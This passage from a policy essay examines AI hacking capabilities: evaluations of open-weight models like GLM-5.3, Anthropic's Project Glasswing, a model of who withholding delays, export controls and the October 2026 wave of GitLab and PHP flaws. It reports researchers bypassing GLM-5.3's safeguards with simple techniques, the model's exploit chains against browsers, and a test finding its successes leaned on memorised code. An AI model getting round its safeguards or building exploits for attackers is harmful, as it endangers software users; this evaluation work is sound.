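They also cannot judge how long the secret will last. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering requiring security clearances for such work and the right to see important findings first. One source complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates measure general ability, and a lab could be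 much further ahead or behind in code-breaking. But if they are even roughly right, secrecy will end years before the world finishes replacing its encryption.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports delaying disclosure while defenders prepare but opposes slowing the research, because rivals may make the same discoveries anyway (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees what, and when.

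The government is not a neutral judge of whether a published finding helps attackers or defenders more, because the NSA both breaks and protects codes. A weakness that endangers American banks may also let the agency read foreign messages until people repair their systems. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the AI companies found them. Only people with access to classified information can answer, and he understands that the cryptographers who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

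## How much time withholding buys, and for whom

Testers can estimate how long a hacking ability stays out of public reach by giving each new open model the same exercises they gave earlier closed models. In 2026 the delay has been a few months. Its value depends on who has to wait and how much defenders fix in the meantime.

### The gap in hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It tested two leading open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and on simulated networks.

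Each of the 70 short tasks called for a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI judged that 18 needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years' security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

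The simulated networks tested whether a model could carry out a many-step attack without help. On the 32-step company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the strongest closed models at hacking. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

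AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave no breakdown by model for those tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from one unusually good release. AISI also treats the network comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it had only a few networks to test on. Those networks lacked the staff and defensive tools that protect a well-run company, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into such a company. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

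The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also came before April, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

Later evidence suggests that open models still took about as long to catch up. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 from February. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and judged it significantly weaker than the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder considered this consistent with a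 lag of four to seven months (*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In the autumn, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good as Mythos 5 on three new networks. Moonshot published the weights in early November, roughly five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users.

Withholding can keep an ability from a criminal for five months, but a criminal who waits for the open model may then pay much less for it. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

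### Mythos Preview and its head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could turn software flaws into working attacks far more reliably than its predecessors. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

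Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. Glasswing was thus a deliberate attempt to use the adaptation buffer.

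The company then widened access in steps. In June it admitted more organisations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In August it began offering the results of the successor model, Mythos 5, without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't be asked to write an exploit. This reaches many more defenders than direct access could, though a thief could still use the list if the flaws hadn't been repaired. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

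By then the defenders' head start had ended. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks of safety testing (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then published them under a permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had similarly capable models, and that such models "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free rival dangerous, but it also has a reason not to admit that a rival has caught up, so its judgement deserves some weight.

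The period from 7 April to the end of August is about 0.4 years. Only Glasswing's partners could work with the model for that whole period. A hospital outside the programme benefited if its suppliers found and fixed flaws in their products and the hospital installed the updates.

### What the Glasswing figures count

The more than 10,000 serious flaws announced in May and the 217 marked as fixed in November were found in different software, although critics of Glasswing often contrast the two figures. Anthropic's partners found the 10,000 in their own systems. The 217 come from a separate project in which Anthropic scans open-source software and reports flaws to the people who maintain it.

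| Figure | Date (2026) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 22 May | Flaws of high or critical severity that about 50 partners found in their own software |
| 37,966 | 2 November | Every possible flaw that Anthropic's models suggested in open-source software, before anyone checked |
| 6,009 | 2 November | Suggestions that outside security firms confirmed as real, out of 6,376 they reviewed |
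| 5,087 | 2 November | Open-source findings that Anthropic or those firms reported to maintainers |
| 629 | 2 November | Reported findings for which maintainers have released a fix |
| 217 | 2 November | Findings that Anthropic marks as fixed in its public ledger |
| 4,866 | 2 November | Findings in the ledger that maintainers have received but that Anthropic does not mark as fixed |

Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000 because the partners have published few details. They also can't use the ledger to see how many of those flaws remain because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, it doesn't include repairs that Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

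The ledger figures come from an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The article gives 4,866 as almost 13 per cent of 5,276 findings, but it is about 92 per cent of them and almost 13 per cent of all 37,966 suggestions. The article also describes the 5,276 as validated, which is too generous because Anthropic (2026) notes on its dashboard that 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms.

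The figure of 217, however, understates the repairs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a finding as patched once a fix has appeared after the report, and 629 findings, or about 12 per cent of those reported, meet that definition. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. Over about the same period, Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 from the 421 recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), an earlier review by the same VulnCheck researcher, Garrity. Maintainers therefore kept making repairs, but slowly compared with the number of reports they received. Anthropic adds that it can't guarantee that users have installed the fixes.

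People still have to check the reports and fix the flaws. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. Many findings were also less serious than the model had rated them. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

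VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the figure would be the same if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time, or if attackers had exploited others unnoticed. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest here too.

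Companies repairing their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the companies did better largely because they can change their own code, while an outsider who reports a flaw has to wait for a volunteer to fix it. The head start was most useful to organisations that Anthropic invited and that had engineers ready to act.

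### Which groups have to wait

Withholding may delay groups other than the ones a developer most wants to stop. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model, copy a hosted one by training on its outputs, or use one built in its own country, while a small hospital can do none of these. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, with three groups: sophisticated adversaries, ordinary defenders, and opportunists who attack only when the means are cheap and easy to get.

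In the model, each group waits for a substitute, meaning another system good enough for the task. A group that is still waiting has the same chance of getting one at every moment. If its yearly rate is *r*, the chance that it has a substitute within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), and the average wait is 1/*r* years. Commey's baseline rates, which he chose for illustration and did not estimate from data, are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

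Releasing the weights gives everyone access at once, so it helps each group only to the extent that the group would otherwise still be waiting. After one year, the effect is as follows:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Access that release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61 per cent | 0.39 units |
| Defenders | 50 per cent | 0.50 units |
| Opportunists | Close to zero | Almost 1 unit |

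Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries if the capability is equally useful to both, because more defenders still lacked a substitute. In Commey's baseline, the capability is slightly more useful to adversaries, which narrows the gap to about 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries. If defenders found substitutes faster than adversaries did, release would help adversaries more.

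Opportunists can turn the net benefit of a release into a net loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unit of access prevents $100 million of damage when defenders have it and causes $100 million when sophisticated adversaries do. Release then prevents about $50 million of damage and causes about $39 million, a net benefit of $11 million. Opportunists with the same access would do another $20 million of damage, and they gain almost all of that access from the release, so the result is a net loss of about $9 million. Any harm that society can't reverse makes the loss bigger.

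Releasing a capability may be a mistake if it arms many people who would never have found a substitute, even if supporters of openness are right that serious attackers, such as intelligence services, will get it anyway. Refusals trained into the model's weights may deter some of the people without a substitute.

Withholding a model does not change what a state can do if it already has an equally good one. Withholding can then be justified only by the benefit of keeping the model from everyone else, which Commey weighs against the protection that defenders lose.

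He also compares four complete policies by running the model on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6 per cent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and open weights without safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on which inputs he allowed, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations when the range of inputs was narrower, and in 32.3 per cent when it was wider. The results show that no policy is best in all circumstances, but a developer can't use them to work out which circumstances apply.

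### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it publicly. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which defenders finish their repairs, *s* the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and *t* the length of the window in years.

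Consider a moment *u* during the window. The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval d*u* at that moment is *m*e^(−*mu*) d*u*. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−*su*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders finish at that moment and in time. Adding up these chances from the start of the window to its end gives the probability of success:

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

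This is the formula in Commey's Proposition 5. Its first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the developer never released the model. The second part lowers that chance to account for the deadline.

With *s* = 0.95 and a window of 0.4 years (about as long as Glasswing's lead over GLM-5.3), the chance depends heavily on how fast defenders work. The third row uses Commey's baseline for *m*.

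| Defenders' rate (*m*) | Average time to protect | Window of 0.4 years | Window of 0.8 years | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 15 per cent | 24 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 2 | 6 months | 47 per cent | 61 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 2.5 | about 5 months | 54 per cent | 68 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 6 | 2 months | 81 per cent | 86 per cent | 86 per cent |

For defenders who need six months on average, doubling the window raises their chance from 47 to 61 per cent. Working three times as fast within the original window raises it to 81 per cent. Paying for more engineers may therefore achieve more than postponing a release, if the money speeds up repairs.

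Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of *m* for open-source software. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to its dashboard as quoted in a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of all the findings they had received. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, only about 39 per cent of those flaws had been patched 0.45 years later. That corresponds to a rate of about 1.1 a year, or a success rate of about 30 per cent in a window of 0.4 years.

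This estimate could be too low, because Anthropic misses some patches and later removed duplicates from its count of reports. It could also be too high, because some of the 629 patches were surely for flaws reported after May and many users install patches late. Either way, the rate is well below Commey's baseline of 2.5. The partners that fixed their own products presumably worked faster, but they have not published the figures needed to calculate a rate.

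The formula leaves out some important complications:

- It treats adversaries' progress as independent of everyone else's. In practice, one public release such as GLM-5.3 gives every group a substitute on the same day.
- It treats access as all or nothing, although a weaker model may be good enough to find a flaw but not to exploit it.
- It follows one typical defender and assumes that no selected partner leaks the model.
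- It assumes that every repair works.

The last assumption is doubtful when AI writes the repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. The study covered only six flaws, all difficult, and newer models may do better. But a defender who installs a faulty patch may stop looking for the flaw while an attacker can still use it.

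AISI's gap of four to seven months compares release dates, so it doesn't supply the missing rates either. *s* depends on when a particular adversary can use a substitute. An adversary may steal a model before any open equivalent exists, or may need months to set up a large open model after downloading it. A developer can't show that its head start protected anyone without recording, for each release, who received early access, how long they took to install protection, and when attackers could first use an equivalent. Commey wants developers to keep these records.

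### What export controls can still delay

Governments can try to gain more time with export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology to foreigners. The United States has applied them to hosted models and to the chips used for training. Khawam argues that such controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only where there is still something to control. Export controls cannot stop the spread of weights that have already been published.

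The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 treated the use of a hosted model as an export. In Commey's terms, the order most hurt users without substitutes, including defenders in the United States. An intelligence service with its own models lost much less. Anthropic was again offering scans with Mythos 5 by August, but the interruption came in the middle of the period when defenders were supposed to be ahead.

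A narrower order could still keep a withheld model from particular foreign organisations and make it harder for rival developers to copy the model by collecting its outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology in this way. The order would work only if the company could check who its customers were, which Anthropic could not do in June.

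Chip controls act earlier, when a rival is still training its next model. In January 2026 the US government eased its rule for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, so that officials consider sales to eligible Chinese customers case by case instead of presuming refusal. But in May it confirmed that companies headquartered in China still need a licence for advanced chips wherever they take delivery. The government also promotes American open models, which may strengthen defenders at home while giving adversaries abroad another substitute.

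The window formula gives a rough idea of what stricter chip controls could achieve. If they halved the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, from 0.95 to 0.475 a year, defenders who need six months on average would see their chance of finishing within 0.4 years rise only from 47 to 51 per cent. If the controls also delayed the first open equivalent, so that the window lasted 0.8 years, the chance would rise to about 70 per cent. Defenders would gain more by working three times as fast.

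As Commey points out, however, chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. China's own rules don't help either, because they cover AI services offered to the public in China and give the government no way to recall copies held abroad.

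## What happened after hacking-capable models became free to download

At the end of August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. People had argued for years about what would happen if such a model became free to download, and now they could observe the effects. Over the next three months, testers established fairly well what GLM-5.3 could do, but what attackers did with it is much less clear.

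### A bigger gain than Z.ai expected

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2. The company credits all the improvement to this training and says on the *GLM-5.3* download page that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". According to Axios, Z.ai intended part of the gain, since it had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. But the model's score on one test of exploiting flaws also more than doubled, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as more than Z.ai had aimed for. A developer that can't predict the effects of further training may have to plan a cautious release in a hurry.

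Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted partners examined it. The company presented the release as help for defenders, saying its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

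The delay apparently didn't cover a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights Z.ai published while it was still checking the main model. In a later test by Anthropic, Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

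The companies on both sides had money at stake. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 2,000 per cent between their listing in January and late June, so the company had reason to advertise its models' abilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but OpenAI sells hosted models that compete with them.

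### What the tests found

Most of the main tests used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model earns up to 16 points for each flaw, with the full score for making V8 run code of an attacker's choosing. The security firm Irregular tested whether the model could carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

| Tester | Method | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
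|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, share of points | 54.4 per cent | Mythos 5: 78.0 per cent |
| CAISI (US government) | ExploitBench, share of points, best of three attempts | 61.1 per cent | Best US model: 100 per cent |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, share of points, one attempt | 52.1 per cent | Opus 4.8: 32.6 per cent |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
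| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different test |

Z.ai's figure is well supported, since two government institutes with no commercial interest got similar results. CAISI's result was probably a little higher because CAISI counted the best of three attempts. Anthropic's figure is far lower only because Anthropic gave no credit for partial success.

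Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are also closer than they look, because two equally capable models would differ by six or more successes over half the time if the attempts were independent. But CAISI found GLM-5.3 clearly weaker than the best US models and about four months behind them. These findings are compatible because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best models available in September. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, estimated a longer lag using a different combined measure.

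Open models' hacking ability rose abruptly. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 failed to make V8 run an attacker's code on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models succeeded on about 20 on average. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on seven.

Japan's institute nearly missed GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), reports that the model at first averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, against 2.80 for its predecessor. The testers checked the records and found that it had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that passed tasks and results to the model, and its average rose to 8.34. Attackers can adjust such settings too, so a low score on one set-up is poor evidence that a model is safe.

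High scores can also mislead. The Japanese testers ran V8 alone, without a real browser's other defences. They also used known flaws, which may have been described in the model's training data. Irregular found signs of this problem in separate tests where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the firm examined. In some of those runs, the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made.

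The model also worked against current browsers. One Anthropic researcher set it to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. Epoch AI did something similar with Firefox. Experts chose the target in both demonstrations, so neither shows that a novice could do the same.

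GLM-5.3's safeguards proved weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that the researchers left out the two-week delay for safety work and that Anthropic profits from the idea that closed models are safer. The criticism of the safeguards still seems fair. Irregular tested the official release, and the model refused none of the attack tasks. People had also posted modified versions online within days.

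### From the first warnings to "Black October"

Some specialists had expected trouble even before GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking cheaper. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expected a black market in private access to open models and thought attackers would probably begin automating their work on a large scale before the end of the year.

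In August, the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model act on a computer. Open-source agents can often run on closed models, so the description alone doesn't establish that the attackers had downloaded a model's weights.

Attacks on GitLab, a platform where programmers store and work on their code, are easier to date:

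- On 20 August, Arghire's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (2026) described attacks through a flaw that let strangers change or delete public projects and user data.
- On 11 September, Arghire's *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026) described another flaw, which let strangers read any file on a GitLab server.
- On 14 September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*, reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added a GitLab flaw to its list of those that attackers were using. Government agencies had three days to install the fix. This may have been the flaw reported on 11 September.

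The August attacks can't have depended on the full GLM-5.3 weights, which Z.ai had not yet published. Attackers could have used an earlier open model, a hosted one, or no AI at all.

In early October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that had made Mythos Preview alarming, and he expected more security incidents, but only because he expected an existing trend to speed up. He argued that people who warned about open weights had in effect predicted that current open models would cripple computer systems and do harm on an unprecedented scale. He thought they would be wrong.

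His argument was reasonable, but a month was a short test. A criminal group needs time to set up a large model and adapt its methods, and victims may not notice a quiet break-in for months. The lack of a catastrophe by early October was evidence against the most alarming forecasts, which were of almost immediate chaos, but it was weak evidence about what would happen by the following spring.

The wave of disclosures that people called "Black October" came soon afterwards. GitLab released emergency fixes on 12 October. Ten days later, it fixed another flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Administrators who had installed the earlier fixes had to update again, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). The newly fixed flaw could let a stranger run code on an organisation's GitLab server. The Hacker News' *Critical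 GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported that it affected versions going back 12 years.

PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, also had two critical flaws. News of the flaws leaked before the developers had fixed them, forcing the developers to schedule emergency repairs, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Normally, they would have had time to make the repairs before the flaws became public.

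Attackers used at least one of the GitLab flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, wrote on 30 October that hackers had used one against the developers of Alpine, a small version of the Linux operating system. The Hacker News (2026), in *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, called it an attempt. Alpine's developers rebuilt the server, a sensible precaution whether or not the attacker got in.

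There seems to be no public estimate of the total damage from the October flaws. The largest reported loss was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals at the end of the month after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. Lambert mentioned the case but warned against reading much into it, because criminals were robbing cryptocurrency firms long before they had capable AI. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

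### How Lambert changed his assessment

When Lambert re-examined his view on 30 October, he first checked whether prominent people had predicted a disaster. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had said that the consequences of its spread "could be severe". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Lambert found Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable, and wrote that the chaos had so far affected only the companies that run large digital products.

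Lambert still thought his earlier argument was mostly right, but he gave more credit to people who had predicted a new period of instability. He distinguished between public infrastructure failing and technology companies having to work much harder to protect their users. By the end of October, there was good evidence that companies were working harder, but Lambert described no infrastructure failures.

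He also used the Firefox demonstration to explain why a flaw doesn't automatically lead to harm. An attacker with that exploit would still need to put it on a website and get people to visit. But the attacker can hire help for the remaining steps, and Irregular's tests suggest that models can already do some of them. GLM-5.3 moved between machines on simulated networks and repaired its own programs when they failed. The extra steps make harm less likely and give defenders more chances to stop it, but may offer less protection as models improve.

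The October wave neither refutes nor confirms Lambert's original claim. Most of it was newly disclosed flaws, and disclosure usually lets someone start repairing them. To judge his claim, researchers would have to compare break-ins and losses before and after August, allowing for those that victims never discover or report.

### A constant share of a growing total

Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Clubic cites VulnCheck for the figure, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

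The percentage stayed stable while the total number of flaws at least doubled, so the number of exploited flaws at least doubled too. With 100,000 flaws, 1.4 per cent is 1,400. The total for 2025 was below 50,000, so the same share gives fewer than 700. If a hospital used the software affected by 2 per cent of exploited flaws (an invented figure), it would have had at most 14 urgent repairs to make in 2025 and about 28 in 2026, probably with the same staff.

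The number of exploited flaws rose about as fast as the number disclosed. If attackers could exploit only a fixed number of flaws, and AI had merely helped defenders find others that no attacker would use, the exploited share would have fallen by half. Better detection could explain part of the rise, because investigators may now notice attacks they would once have missed.

The final share for 2026 could be higher, since attackers have had little time to use flaws disclosed in the autumn. It still wouldn't measure damage, because a flaw used against one company counts the same as a flaw used against thousands.

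Software companies were also fixing more flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). This figure's similarity to the number of exploited flaws is a coincidence. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models, so at least part of the increase in discovered flaws came from people trying to make software safer.

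### Who is using which models?

Attackers may be running open models in private, misusing hosted models, or exploiting flaws that defenders found and announced. If they mainly use open models, the case for withholding weights gets stronger. If they mainly use hosted ones, developers need to improve their safeguards and their checks on customers. If they mainly exploit announced flaws, governments and companies should concentrate on fixing flaws faster and timing disclosure better.

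These explanations can all apply to the same attack. A defender might use a hosted model to find a flaw in a piece of software, and the software's developer might announce a fix. A criminal might then use an open model to work out overnight how to attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix.

Defenders' use of AI seems to be the best explanation for the growth in *disclosed* flaws, which began before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights. The Linux kernel project's burst of disclosures came in July, and Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had been searching for flaws since April. Open models probably contributed too, because Z.ai had already reported more than 2,400 findings from its own.

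It is much harder to determine which models helped attackers *exploit* flaws. Saxe explains that hosted models were risky for attackers because providers keep logs, which could reveal an attacker's methods and targets if someone later discovered the attack. An attacker who runs an open model on private machines leaves no logs with a provider. OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders at Hugging Face in July, but Z.ai can't do the same for a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

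This difference distorts the public evidence. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with open ones, and investigators can identify the model in half of the hosted cases but only 5 per cent of the open ones. They would document 50 attacks with hosted models and five with open ones, and an observer might conclude that open models were a minor problem. These figures are invented, but the bias is probably real. It weakens Lambert's argument from the lack of public evidence, but that lack isn't evidence that hidden attacks are common.

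Better evidence would include the following:

| What investigators could look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A model's files on a server that police seize or a criminal hijacks | The attacker used an open model |
| Requests in a provider's logs that match the attack | The attacker used a hosted model |
| Attacks that begin before defenders know of the flaw | The attacker found or bought it independently, with or without AI |
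| Attacks that begin only after an announcement | The attacker probably worked from defenders' information |
| A rise in attacks after new weights appear, but not after similar hosted releases | Open models are adding to the number of attacks |

Japan's institute mentioned reports of attackers running open-weight models inside cloud accounts they had taken over. Such a case shows that attackers are using open models, but not that they needed one to succeed. Cloud companies could look for more cases and publish totals without naming the victims.

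In the August and September GitLab cases, attacks began soon after disclosure, which supports the view that attackers follow announcements. Attackers could have done this without AI, since a published fix often shows an expert where the flaw was. An open model might let less skilled people do the same work, or let a skilled team do it for many more flaws. Investigators would need to recover the attackers' tools to find out whether they used one.

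Comparing attacks before and after a release would also be difficult, because closed models improved during the same months, defenders disclosed more flaws, and investigators paid closer attention. Researchers could check whether attacks increased most in the areas where a new open model had improved most. A rise in browser attacks after GLM-5.3, with little change in ordinary password theft, would be stronger evidence of the model's effect than a rise in all attacks.

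### Repair has become the bottleneck

Flaws used to be hard to find, which seriously limited software security. GitLab fixed a 12-year-old flaw only in October 2026, although many organisations had depended on the affected versions throughout that time. Models can now search old code much faster than people, but repairs have not kept up.

Microsoft's October total shows that writing fixes is no longer the main difficulty for a company of its size. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects are slower to write them, as Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws also suggests. Users then have to install each fix.

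Even skilled administrators can install an update and leave a flaw in place. After the attack on their server, Alpine's developers found that upgrading GitLab was not enough, because their copy of Ruby, the language in which much of GitLab is written, had the same flaw. They build an operating system, so they could track down the problem. A small hospital might have installed the GitLab update, recorded the job as finished and remained exposed.

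In June, Saxe argued that defenders were fixing the flaws they found with leading models far faster than attackers were exploiting previously unknown ones. That may still be true, but once a developer announces a flaw, defenders are protected only if they install the fix before an attacker learns to exploit it. In September, that took attackers a day, so even a US agency that met CISA's three-day deadline might have been too late.

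## Which harms a society can recover from and which it cannot

A hospital that loses its computers to criminals can usually rebuild them from backups, but it can't bring back a patient who died while they were down. Five questions help to show whether society can absorb a particular harm:

1. How fast does the harm spread?
2. Does a defence exist?
3. How long does the defence take to reach people?
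4. Can anyone reverse the losses?
5. Can victims protect themselves?

The answers differ a great deal between a software flaw, an AI-made sexual image of a real person and an engineered pathogen.

| Test | Software flaw | Sexual image | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days once attackers have an exploit | Minutes to make, hours to circulate | Slow at first, then exponential |
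| Defence | Usually a fix | Removal and blocking, both partial | Depends on the pathogen; perhaps no vaccine at first |
| Time to reach people | Days to years | Days on large websites; never for private copies | Months for a new vaccine |
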